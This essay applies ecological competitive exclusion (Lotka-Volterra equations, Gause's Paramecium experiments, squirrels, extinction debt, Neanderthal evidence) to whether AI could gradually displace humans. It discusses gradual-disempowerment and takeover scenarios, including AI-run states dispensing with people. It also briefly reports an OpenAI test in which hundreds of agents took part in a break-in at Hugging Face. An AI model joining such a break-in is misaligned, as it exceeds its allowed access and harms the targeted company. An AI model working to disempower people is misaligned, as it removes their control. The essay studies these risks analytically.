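# Could AI displace humans without conflict? Competitive exclusion, the Neanderthals and the early signs

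## What would displacement without conflict mean?

In ecology, competitive exclusion occurs when two populations live on the same limiting resource and the one that uses it more effectively eliminates the other. A limiting resource is whatever runs short first and stops a population from growing, such as food or light. The winning population does not have to attack the other. It feeds and breeds a little better, which leaves less of the resource for the other population, and over many generations the other population dwindles. Writers have asked since the nineteenth century whether machines could do the same to people, and economists and AI researchers now study the question too.

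### Competition without a fight

A population that loses such a contest loses its niche, the set of resources and conditions on which it can maintain itself. Ecologists distinguish two kinds of niche, described in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Competition Is a Negative Interaction in which Species Overlap*. The fundamental niche is everything a species could live on, given its physiology. The realized niche is the part of this that competitors and other species leave available. A strong rival can shrink the realized niche almost to nothing without changing the fundamental niche.

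In exploitation competition, one population harms another only by using up what it needs. In interference competition, one population harms another directly, by fighting it, driving it off, or blocking its access to a resource that is still there. Interference does not have to be violent, and *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* allows for passive forms as well as aggressive ones. A teaching page from the University of Idaho gives the example of the black walnut, which kills the plants around it by releasing a toxin into the soil. Which kind of competition occurs often depends on the resource. *Resource competition and technological diversity*, which applies the distinction to firms, links fighting to resources that rivals cannot divide and exploitation to resources that they can. People and AI systems both depend on electricity and money, which are easy to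 divide.

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the theory as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and admitted that all four words were ambiguous. The longer version is roughly that when two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other completely.

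Hardin illustrates competitive exclusion with a savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, charging each depositor in proportion to what they hold. Neither depositor touches the other's account, yet the one earning 2 percent ends up with nothing. The two-million ceiling stands for finite food and shelter, and the interest rates stand for the speed at which two species produce offspring. The size of the gap between the rates affects only how long the displacement takes. Starting from equal deposits, the depositor earning 2.01 percent would need about 7,000 years to own two-thirds of the money and about 47,000 years to own 99 percent. At 4 percent against 2, reaching 99 percent would take about 240 years.

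Without the ceiling in this example, the depositor on 2 percent would keep growing richer forever, and only their share of the total would shrink. Whether a less effective population ends up poor or just less important therefore depends on whether the resource it lives on can keep growing.

Hardin added that one can accept the principle without believing that nature is "red in tooth and claw". The principle implies that when two similar populations live side by side, something must allow them to coexist.

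### From Butler to gradual disempowerment

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, who had got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, asked what would succeed humans as the dominant creature on earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines could not yet breed, he wrote, but people bred them because each improvement served some human interest. Every day more people spent their lives tending machines or building better ones. Butler saw no battle in this process, but he ended the letter by calling for one. He urged people to destroy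 every machine at once, and argued that if they could not, this only proved that their servitude had already begun.

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) has a chapter on the same theme, and some readers took it for mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), explaining that the chapter only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. It would therefore be a mistake to read him as a sober forecaster.

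More than a century later, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin put forward the proposition in earnest. In *Artificial Life*, a 1990 report published as a book chapter in 1991, they expected a new class of organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones as simple tools, in a symbiosis where one species rewrites the other's genome to benefit both. Economic and political pressures would then push the artificial organisms towards human levels of complexity and beyond, which "may engender competition with humans". They would also evolve fast, because a designer can write improvements directly into the next generation, while natural selection depends on chance mutations. Farmer and Belin did not regard this as plainly bad, and thought the successors might turn out wiser than people. Their sharpest warning was about conflict, in the form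 of self-reproducing weapons.

The idea took its current form in January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their roles, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by the AI systems. Most earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a sudden loss of control. By October 2026 the slower version had reached general news, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). In November, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opened with a line from Butler's letter, in which Butler reasons that machines will treat people kindly because machines depend on people. Lo and Zhao use a formal model of the two populations to study what happens if that dependence fades.

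### Why the Neanderthals?

People looking for a precedent often turn to the Neanderthals, who lived across Eurasia for more than 300,000 years but vanished after only a few thousand years alongside modern humans (the *Homo sapiens* of the Ice Age). Scientists have long proposed that modern humans prevailed because they were more intelligent, as Cottier (2026) recounts in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*. If they are right, the case fits the comparison with AI, since an established human population disappeared after a more intelligent newcomer arrived. Essayists often make this comparison. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*, likens people alive today to the Neanderthals and describes a "quiet replacement" of human intelligence. A commenter in an online forum thread, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*,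 expects people to die out as earlier human relatives did if AI becomes "ecologically competitive with us".

Theory also supports the choice. Darwin expected competition to be most severe between close relatives, because they fill nearly the same place in nature, and Hardin quotes several passages where he says so. Neanderthals and modern humans were very close relatives.

The same point makes the comparison awkward for AI, which is not related to humans and does not eat their food. Any overlap exists because people train AI to do human work. The Neanderthals also did not build their successors or decide how many there should be. The claim that modern humans were more intelligent is disputed too. The July 2026 study that Cottier reports estimated the volumes of Neanderthal brain regions from the inner surfaces of skulls. It found that several overlapped with those of modern humans and argued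 that Neanderthal cognition may have rivalled our own. Brain volume is a crude guide to ability, so this does not settle the question, but it does mean that nobody can simply assume modern humans displaced the Neanderthals by being more intelligent.

### Four outcomes

Butler pictured people as well-kept animals, Farmer and Belin wrote about successors, and the forum commenter meant extinction. All three count as displacement, in which one population loses its place to another, and people arguing about displacement often switch between these outcomes without noticing.

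In the mildest outcome, the population keeps a niche of its own and lives there on its own terms, but the niche is narrower than before. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, uses bacteria as an example. After animals and plants evolved, some single-celled organisms went on living much as they had before, and others moved into the animals' guts. People might keep a place in a similar way, because they need things that machines do not, such as oxygen and organic food.

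People could also lose influence while living well. Butler thought that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. Their numbers and comfort could both rise even as they lost the power to decide. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the world, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure what they need. The first could lead to the second, because a population that depends on someone else's discretion, as a dog depends on its owner, has little to fall back on if its treatment changes. Butler's answer was that the machines would always need people, in particular to build more machines.

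In absorption, a population disappears as a separate group but part of it continues within another. Neanderthals left DNA in people alive today through admixture, the interbreeding of two populations. Hardin's principle excludes this possibility because it applies only to populations that do not interbreed. People and AI cannot interbreed, so the nearest equivalent is a merger of functions. The *Scientific American* essay describes possible hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations and research. Opinions differ on whether absorption counts as survival. The forum commenter thought it does not, because carrying the Neanderthals' "ghosts around in our chromosomes" is a poor substitute for having Neanderthals.

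Extinction means that no members of a population remain anywhere. Most people think of this outcome when they hear "displacement", but it requires the most to go wrong. Hardin's principle describes a single shared territory, so a population that loses in one place may survive in another, and its decline could stop at any of the milder outcomes. Lo and Zhao's model can end with no humans left, but only under particular conditions, including that AI can grow without human help.

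### Three senses of "without conflict"

The phrase "without conflict" combines three claims: nobody kills, nobody coerces, and nobody intends the displacement. Each can be true while the others are false. The black walnut kills neighbouring plants without intending to. A government that moves people off their land at gunpoint coerces them, even if it kills no one. A shop that cuts its prices to ruin the shop next door intends the ruin, but neither kills nor coerces.

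The absence of killing does not guarantee survival. In exploitation competition, individuals still starve or fail to raise young because a rival got to the food first. A population can also disappear without any early deaths if births stay below deaths for long enough.

"No coercion" is the hardest of the three to maintain over time. The *Scientific American* essay imagines two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. At first, neither state coerces anyone, but the second grows stronger, might conquer the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people. Gradual disempowerment can also involve coercion. In some of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, states use AI to coerce their citizens, though their argument does not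 require the AI to have a plan.

Selection can make a trait more common without anyone intending it to spread. Lo and Zhao apply this to AI lineages, families of AI systems that share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or a training recipe and pass on their behaviour to successors. If a behaviour leads people to deploy and copy a system more often, that behaviour becomes more common, whether or not any system aims to reproduce. The people involved do have aims, and their many separate choices can add up to an outcome that nobody chose. A firm that replaces its staff with software intends to save money, and the *Scientific American* essay suggests that in any partnership with machines, humans may be the ones who bring the wish to dominate.

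Exploitation competition, strictly defined, excludes direct killing and coercion, but it may or may not be intentional. The distinction between violence and intent also matters for the evidence, because archaeologists can identify a weapon wound on a skeleton but cannot tell from bones whether the newcomers wanted the Neanderthals gone.

### What "more capable" means in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now work as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in September 2026. They also describe an OpenAI test in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI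 models. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Skorburg argues that reliability lags well behind capability in today's agents, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. Closing it, Skorburg argues, will mostly mean rebuilding human work around what AI can do. Skorburg worries most about this rebuilding, "not a rebellion".

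## When can one population drive out another without attacking it?

In Hardin's savings bank, both depositors draw on a single pot, so the one with the lower interest rate loses. But most populations share only part of what they live on. A rival may eat half of the same foods, or eat them in a different season, and a population that is worse at using the shared part may survive on the rest. Whether it does depends on how much the two overlap and how unequal they are as competitors. Ecologists have had equations for weighing these two factors since the 1920s.

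### The competition equations

The mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838 that a population's growth slows as its environment fills up. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended this to two competing populations in the 1920s, as *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) recounts. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, write the equations like this:

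dx₁/dt = r₁x₁ (1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂) / K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂ (1 − (x₂ + a₂₁x₁) / K₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dx₁/dt and dx₂/dt are how fast those sizes change. The maximum growth rates, r₁ and r₂, are how fast each population would grow if nothing limited it. The carrying capacities, K₁ and K₂, are the population sizes that the environment can support when the other population is absent.

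The competition coefficients, a₁₂ and a₂₁, measure how much each population limits the other's growth. The coefficient a₁₂ is the effect of one member of population 2 on population 1's growth, relative to the effect of one of population 1's own members. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two members of population 2 slow population 1's growth as much as one of its own members does. If it is 0, population 2 has no effect, and if it is 1, each member of population 2 has as much effect as a member of population 1.

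The equations don't depend on how the populations harm each other, so they cover both exploitation and interference, and one population can disappear under either.

To find out who wins, suppose that population 2 has filled the environment and that only a handful of population 1 remain. Then x₂ equals K₂ and x₁ is close to zero. Putting these values into the first equation gives population 1's growth rate per member:

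r₁ (1 − a₁₂K₂ / K₁)

This is its growth rate when rare. If it is positive, the handful multiply and the population recovers. If it is negative, they dwindle further. The same reasoning gives r₂(1 − a₂₁K₁ / K₂) for population 2. Each of the two rates can be positive or negative, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Population 2 grows when rare | Population 2 shrinks when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 grows when rare | The two coexist | Population 1 wins |
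| Population 1 shrinks when rare | Population 2 wins | The winner depends on starting numbers |

If both populations coexist, their sizes settle where neither grows any more. This happens when x₁ + a₁₂x₂ = K₁ and x₂ + a₂₁x₁ = K₂, and solving the pair gives:

x₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

x₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

In the outcome that depends on starting numbers, whichever population is scarce keeps shrinking, so an established population can hold off a newcomer that would have won if it had started with larger numbers. This requires a₁₂ times a₂₁ to be greater than 1, which means that, on balance, members of the two populations harm each other more than their own kind. Poisoning the soil, as the black walnut does, can have this effect, but competing for the same food normally does not.

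The maximum growth rates do not appear in the formulas for the final sizes, so they affect how quickly the contest ends but not who wins it. In Hardin's account, the population that multiplies faster does take over, because his bank regularly confiscates half of everybody's money and the depositor on the higher rate makes up the loss sooner. The equations can include such losses. If a fraction m of each population dies every year however crowded it is, the effective carrying capacity falls from K to K(1 − m/r), and it falls less for a population with a high r. Fast growth is therefore a much greater advantage when losses are heavy.

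### A worked example

Suppose population 1 has a carrying capacity of 100, population 2 has a carrying capacity of 120, and both have a maximum growth rate of 2 percent a year. Without crowding, either would double in about 35 years.

Suppose first that both competition coefficients are 0.9, so that the two populations live in almost the same way. Population 1's growth rate when rare is 0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 120/100), or −0.16 percent a year, while Population 2's growth rate when rare is +0.5 percent. Population 1 therefore dies out, but very slowly, taking about 430 years to halve once it is scarce. If the numbers are in thousands, a remnant of 1,000 would at first shrink by one or two members a year, which a careful census could easily miss.

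Now suppose that both coefficients are 0.7. Population 1's growth rate when rare rises to +0.32 percent, and the two coexist, with population 1 at about 31 and population 2 at about 98. Population 2 is still the stronger competitor, and both carrying capacities are unchanged. Because the overlap is smaller, population 1 survives instead of going extinct, but at less than a third of the size it would have on its own.

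| Both coefficients | Population 1's growth when rare, per year | Population 2's growth when rare, per year | Final sizes of populations 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.80% | +1.17% | 53 and 93 |
| 0.7 | +0.32% | +0.83% | 31 and 98 |
| 0.8 | +0.08% | +0.67% | 11 and 111 |
| 0.9 | −0.16% | +0.50% | 0 and 120 |
| 1.3 | −1.12% | −0.17% | 100 and 0, or 0 and 120 |

The threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. Population 1 survives in tiny numbers just below the threshold and disappears just above it. For centuries, a population that will settle at 1 percent of its former size looks much the same as one that will disappear.

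The competition coefficients can differ. If each member of population 2 slows population 1's growth only 0.5 times as much as one of population 1's own members does, while each member of population 1 slows population 2's growth 1.3 times as much as one of population 2's own members does, population 1 drives out population 2 despite having a smaller carrying capacity.

The equations treat populations as smooth quantities, but real populations are made up of individuals, who may by chance die young or leave no offspring. Badali and Zilman calculated how this randomness affects two evenly matched populations. When their niches overlapped completely, one population drifted to extinction in a time that grew roughly in proportion to the carrying capacity. When the overlap was even slightly incomplete, the time grew exponentially with the carrying capacity, so two large populations in nearly the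 same niche would in practice coexist. This protection can be much weaker when the populations are unequal. In the example above, a population reduced to 31 would be at risk of dying out by chance, while one of 31,000 would be fairly safe.

The same calculation gives the chance that a single newcomer will establish itself among evenly matched residents. In a large population, this chance is about 1 minus the overlap, or 30 percent at an overlap of 0.7 and 10 percent at 0.9. Many potential displacements therefore fail at the start.

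### Living on the least

The competition coefficients summarize competition between populations but don't explain it. In the early 1980s the American ecologist David Tilman proposed an explanation based on the resource they compete for. Each population has a resource level, which Tilman called R* (pronounced "R star"), at which births just balance deaths. The population grows when the resource is above R* and shrinks when it is below.

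When populations compete for one limiting resource, the one that can live on the lowest level of it drives out the others. This is the R* rule, where R* is the resource level at which a population can just replace its dead. A growing population uses up the resource until it falls to that population's R*, and then the population stops growing. A second population with a lower R* can still grow at that point, so it pulls the resource down further, and the first population can no longer replace its dead.

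A common formula for the growth rate per member is μR/(k + R) − m, where R is the amount of the resource available, μ is the highest rate of reproduction, m is the death rate, and k is the resource level at which reproduction runs at half its maximum. Growth is zero when R equals R* = mk/(μ − m). Suppose species A has a μ of 1 per day and a k of 9, species B has a μ of 0.5 and a k of 2, and both lose a tenth of their members daily. When food is plentiful, A grows more than twice as fast as B. But A's R* is 1, while B's is only 0.5. A takes an early lead, then starves as B reduces the food below the level A needs.

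The death rate can change which species wins. If both species lose 40 percent of their members a day, A's R* rises to 6 and B's to 8, so A wins. The frugal species, B, has the advantage when the death rate is low, and the fast species, A, has it when the death rate is high.

The R* rule describes pure exploitation competition, since the two species never need to meet. Under the same rule, two species with two limiting resources can coexist only if each has the lower R* for one of them. An alga that is good at living on little nitrogen can live beside one that is good at living on little phosphorus.

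In *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* (2007), Dybzinski and Tilman tested the rule on pairs of prairie plants for eleven years. They first grew each species alone to measure how far it drew down the nitrate in the soil and the light near the ground. The species that could live on less of both generally excluded the other, and only a few pairs coexisted. The plots had uniform soil, regular water, little disturbance and few plant-eating animals, and Dybzinski and Tilman concluded that other mechanisms help keep natural communities diverse. Most other good tests also used plants or algae, usually in laboratory vessels, so the evidence for animals is much thinner.

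### Overlap against advantage

The ecologist Peter Chesson combined these ideas into a general account of coexistence. According to Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, the outcome depends on two quantities. One is the niche overlap, ρ (rho), which runs from 0 for species that share no resources to 1 for species that use resources in identical proportions. The other is the ratio of the two species' average fitness, κ₁/κ₂ (kappa). In the model that Chesson uses, a species has high fitness if it can harvest much more than it needs to maintain itself, and if its growth does not suffer much when resources become scarcer. The two species coexist when:

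ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

If the overlap is two-thirds, one species must be more than 1.5 times as fit as the other to exclude it. If the overlap is complete, any advantage is enough, as in Hardin's bank. In the worked example, the overlap equals the competition coefficients and population 2 is 1.2 times as fit as population 1. At an overlap of 0.9, population 2 needs to be more than 1.11 times as fit, so population 1 dies out. At 0.7, it would need to be more than 1.43 times as fit, so population 1 survives.

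By the same formula, a much fitter species can exclude its rival even when they overlap only slightly. If it is ten times as fit, an overlap just over 0.1 is enough. But a fitter species harms its rival only to the extent that they overlap, so if they share nothing, no fitness advantage is large enough to exclude the rival. Much of the later argument about AI depends on how much AI and humans overlap.

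Similar fitness therefore makes it easier for species to coexist, while similar ways of life make it harder. Darwin expected close relatives to compete hardest because they live in similar ways. But relatives may also be similarly fit, which would slow exclusion or prevent it.

Ecologists have objected that overlap and fitness are hard to separate in practice, because a species that switches to a new food usually changes both. ρ and κ are therefore better for describing why two species coexist than for predicting the effect of a particular change.

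A predator can also help the weaker competitor survive if it mainly eats the stronger one, as in a case Chesson describes. The stronger species then has to reproduce more to make up its losses, so it needs more food and its fitness falls. This makes the two competitors more equal.

### Gause's test tubes

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause published the best-known experiments on competitive exclusion in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He wrote that the theory was very hard to check in nature because a species that loses in one niche may win in another, so he used test tubes, which each offered a single niche. In the main series, he put 20 individuals of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, into some tubes, 20 of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia* into others, and 20 of each into a third set. Every day he spun the tubes to force the animals to the bottom, poured off the old liquid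 and added a standard dose of fresh bacteria for them to eat.

Each species grew to a steady level when kept alone. When the two were kept together, both grew until about the eighth day, when they were using all the available food. *P. caudatum* then declined as *P. aurelia* kept increasing at its expense, though neither species eats the other. Gause repeated the experiment in a medium that suited the animals better, and reported that one species always displaced the other entirely under these conditions.

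When Gause grew each species alone on the lower of two food levels, *P. aurelia* reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. He calculated that a given volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*, and he used this ratio and its inverse as competition coefficients. With those coefficients, each species has a growth rate of practically zero when rare, so neither should have displaced the other on food consumption alone.

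*P. aurelia* won because of how Gause counted the cultures. Every day he removed a tenth of each culture to count it and then threw the sample away, which had the same effect as the confiscations in Hardin's bank. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it recovered sooner from each loss and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* would have used to recover. Gause attributed the victory mainly to this faster multiplication.

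The winner also depended on which bacteria the two species ate. Gause fed them *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, whose waste holds back *P. caudatum*. Without this waste, *P. caudatum* multiplies faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still tolerates waste products better. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* would have the advantage where speed of growth matters more, and *P. aurelia* where resistance to waste does.

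Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes another pairing, in which *P. caudatum* coexisted in the same tube with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. *P. caudatum* ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast cells.

### Is the principle circular?

Gause's results convinced many ecologists that two species could not share a niche. Hardin summarized the idea in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist," but he thought that no experiment, including Gause's, could prove or disprove it.

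If an experimenter puts two similar species together and one dies out, the experimenter takes the result as confirming the competitive exclusion principle. If both survive, the experimenter assumes that they differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. Three critics whom Hardin quotes saw "a danger of a circular process here". Hardin agreed that the procedure was circular but defended it by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody can observe that law on its own, because gravity acts on every body in the universe. Physicists test it as part of a larger theory, and Hardin argued that ecologists should treat competitive exclusion the same way.

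Cole (1960) disputed this defence a few months later in *Competitive Exclusion*, published in *Science*, arguing that there was little reason to believe the principle as usually formulated. Cole warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

The charge is strong against the four-word version, because almost any two species differ somehow. It is weaker against the version based on growth rates when rare, because researchers can reduce one population, leave its rival at full strength and watch whether the first recovers. They can get a negative answer without first deciding whether the niches are "the same". However, they have to measure each case and can predict little from the general principle.

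Even with careful measurement, it may not be possible to predict which species will win. Hardin cites the work of Thomas Park, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even under identical conditions. This is what we would expect if starting numbers and luck decide the outcome. But flour beetles also eat each other's eggs, so the experiments do not show exploitation competition alone.

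Mathematicians have found limits to the principle too. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species coexist on only four resources. Earlier proofs that species can't outnumber their resources had assumed that each species' growth rises in a straight line with the amount of each resource. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, modelled species arranged by a trait such as prey size. They found that species can coexist however similar they are if competition falls sharply as soon as they differ a little, but that the survivors end up spaced apart if competition stays strong between similar species and then drops away. How much species must differ to coexist therefore depends on how competition weakens as they become less alike, which is rarely known outside a laboratory.

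### The paradox of the plankton

In summer, the open water of a lake or sea contains dozens of species of microscopic algae. They all need light and much the same scarce nutrients, and the water keeps mixing, so one species should outcompete all the others. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why this does not happen.

Hutchinson's main answer was that competition among the algae never finishes. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the environment takes to change significantly. In a laboratory, one species replaces the other long before conditions change. Among algae, which reproduce within days or weeks, the two times are similar, so by the time one species is close to winning, the season has changed and another has the advantage. For birds and mammals, which live for years, exclusion is much slower than the seasons. Because these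 animals have to cope with the whole range of conditions, competition among them can finish despite the changes.

He also considered other explanations. Some algae need vitamins that their less efficient rivals release into the water, so they depend on those rivals surviving. A predator may hold back the stronger of two species. Constant change alone would make some species die out by chance, yet sediments show that the same common algae lived together in one pond for very long periods.

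Hutchinson called the principle "in a certain sense tautological" and thought this made it useful. When its conclusion is false, at least one of its assumptions must be false too, and biologists can look for which one. More recently, some researchers have questioned the assumption that the algae compete at all. Sidik reports in *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?* that they think the cells are so far apart, relative to their size, that each feeds mainly on the nutrients around it and takes little from the others.

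A computer simulation gives limited support to Hutchinson's point about timing. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) describes two kinds of forager on a grid of 2,500 cells where food grows back. The foragers could take food and occupy space but could not attack each other, and they differed only in how readily they reproduced. Under constant conditions, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in all ten runs, after about 650 generations on average. When Stevenson made the faster breeder somewhat less fertile, elimination took about 1,220 generations.

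With summers and winters, the two could coexist, because the slow breeders stored food for the winter and the fast ones recovered quickly in spring. But they coexisted only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. Fast breeding could also be a weakness. In one version with harsh winters, the fastest breeders died out in every run without competitors, because they multiplied until none had enough stored food to survive. A changing environment can therefore protect a weaker competitor, but it won't necessarily do so.

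### Red and grey squirrels

Britain's squirrels seem to be a clear example of one species displacing another without attacking it. People brought grey squirrels from North America and began releasing them in the 1870s, and greys have since replaced the native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. The two species eat similar food and live in the same woods, and greys do not hunt reds.

Greys do have competitive advantages over red squirrels. They digest acorns better, which helps them in oak woods, and they reach higher densities in broadleaved woodland. In *Alien species and interspecific competition* (2004), Gurnell and colleagues compared woods with and without greys. Adult reds were about as likely to stay in woods with greys as in woods without them, but fewer young reds settled where there were more greys.

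A virus also causes much of the red squirrels' decline. Many greys carry squirrelpox, which rarely makes them ill but kills most of the red squirrels that catch it. In the model in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (Tompkins, White and Boots, 2003), competition alone was too slow to account for the recorded decline, and adding the virus brought the model much closer to the records. *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton and colleagues, 2006) estimates that red squirrels declined 17 to 25 times faster where the local greys carried the virus than where they did not.

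Greys have also replaced reds in parts of northern Italy without any sign of the virus. Competition alone can therefore displace reds, but it takes much longer. The British case still counts as displacement without intent or fighting, though it is not exploitation competition, because the reds killed by squirrelpox did not die from lack of food. Someone who knew only that the greys had prospered and the reds had vanished would probably overestimate the role of the greys' better use of resources. The same problem arises with the Neanderthals, for whom researchers have also built competition models.

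The red squirrel is not in danger of extinction, since it lives across Europe and northern Asia. In Britain it survives mainly in Scotland, on islands and in conifer forests, where grey squirrels have less of an advantage.

### How often do competitors cause extinctions?

People have moved thousands of species around the world, in effect running an uncontrolled experiment. The results suggest that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to eliminate a species.

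In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Doherty and colleagues linked introduced predators, such as cats and rats, to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58 percent of the known modern extinctions in these groups. Other causes, such as habitat loss, often contributed.

Nobody has produced a comparable list for competitors. Davis reviewed the evidence in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) and found few cases of a newcomer driving a native species extinct through competition. According to Sax and Gaines in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), about 2,000 introduced plant species have established themselves in New Zealand, roughly as many as there were natives, but only three native plants have disappeared.

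As a weaker competitor retreats, it usually holds on longest in the places that suit it best and its rival least. The two species overlap less there, so the weaker one may be able to increase when it is rare. But a predator with plenty of other prey can follow the last members of a species into such places. On islands, cats that live mainly on introduced rabbits have kept hunting native birds long after the birds became too scarce to support the cats.

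These figures include only species that have vanished everywhere. Local disappearances and sharp declines are much more common. A native plant that once covered a valley and now survives on one rocky slope does not appear in the extinction statistics. The record therefore supports the view that competition more often reduces a population to a marginal one than drives it extinct.

### Extinction debt

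The record may also look better than it is, because competitive exclusion is slow. Extinction debt is the number of species or populations that will die out under present conditions but have not yet done so. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May and colleagues, 1994) introduced the term with a model of species that live in scattered patches of habitat. When people destroy some of the patches, some species can no longer colonize new patches as fast as they lose old ones. They still look healthy in the patches that remain, and the last of them may die out generations after the destruction has stopped. In this model the best competitors disappear first, because they are poor at spreading, so being dominant in a place does not protect a species against a change in the conditions that support it.

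Field studies have found delays of this kind. Vellend and colleagues, in *Extinction debt of forest plants persists for more than a century following habitat fragmentation* (2006), compared woodlands in Belgium and England. Small, isolated woods in the region that had lost its forest more recently still held more slow-spreading plants than they could be expected to keep.

Introduced competitors can create the same debt. In *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013), Gilbert and Levine studied Californian grassland where European grasses have pushed native wildflowers into refuges that are small and far apart. The wildflowers still grow there, but in a model based on the study's measurements, some of them died out over centuries, so their survival today may not mean that the two groups have reached a balance. New Zealand's plants may carry a similar debt. Most of the introductions there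 happened within the last two hundred years, which is less than half the half-life in the worked example.

A population's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. A count of 31 could come from a stable population or from one on its way to zero. The difference is whether the population would recover if something reduced it further, which researchers can estimate from births and deaths long before the last member dies. A slow decline also leaves time to change the outcome. In the worked example, lowering both competition coefficients from 0.9 to 0.8 at any point before population 1 died out would allow it to recover, though more slowly than it had declined.

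## What do bones and ancient DNA show about the last Neanderthals?

Researchers can't count Neanderthal births and deaths, so they have to rely on bones, tools and damaged DNA, little of which survives from the Neanderthals' last few thousand years. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* (Slimak, Vimala and colleagues, 2024) reports only ten sites in Eurasia with Neanderthal remains directly dated to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago.

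### How long the two populations overlapped

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans arrived more than once. According to Slimak and colleagues, one group used Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône in southern France, about 54,000 years ago. Neanderthals then returned and used it until about 43,000 years ago, so that group did not displace them for long.

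Modern humans were present in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). They overlapped with Neanderthals for about 7,000 years there, or 14,000 years across Europe if their stay at Mandrin counts. In any one valley the overlap was probably much shorter. Radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two populations never lived in Belgium at the same time. While Neanderthals were at Goyet, a Belgian cave, modern humans were at Ranis in Germany, about 600 kilometres to the east, according to *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025). Two populations can compete for food only where they share territory, so the local overlap matters more than the continental one.

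All these dates are uncertain. After 50,000 years, only about one four-hundredth of a bone's original radiocarbon remains, so a trace of modern carbon can make the bone look thousands of years too young. Such contamination is probably why some Belgian Neanderthals have radiocarbon dates as recent as 36,000 years ago.

Stone tools can fill some of the gaps in the record of bones and DNA, but only if archaeologists know who made them. Archaeologists long credited Neanderthals with the Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking common from Burgundy to northern Spain about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. Slimak and colleagues favour a 2023 proposal that modern humans made these tools. If that proposal is right, Neanderthals had lost much of that region earlier than most archaeologists assumed.

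### Reading population size and inbreeding from a genome

Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Heterozygosity is the share of positions at which the two copies differ. In a population that stays the same size for a long time, it is roughly:

H ≈ 4Nₑμ

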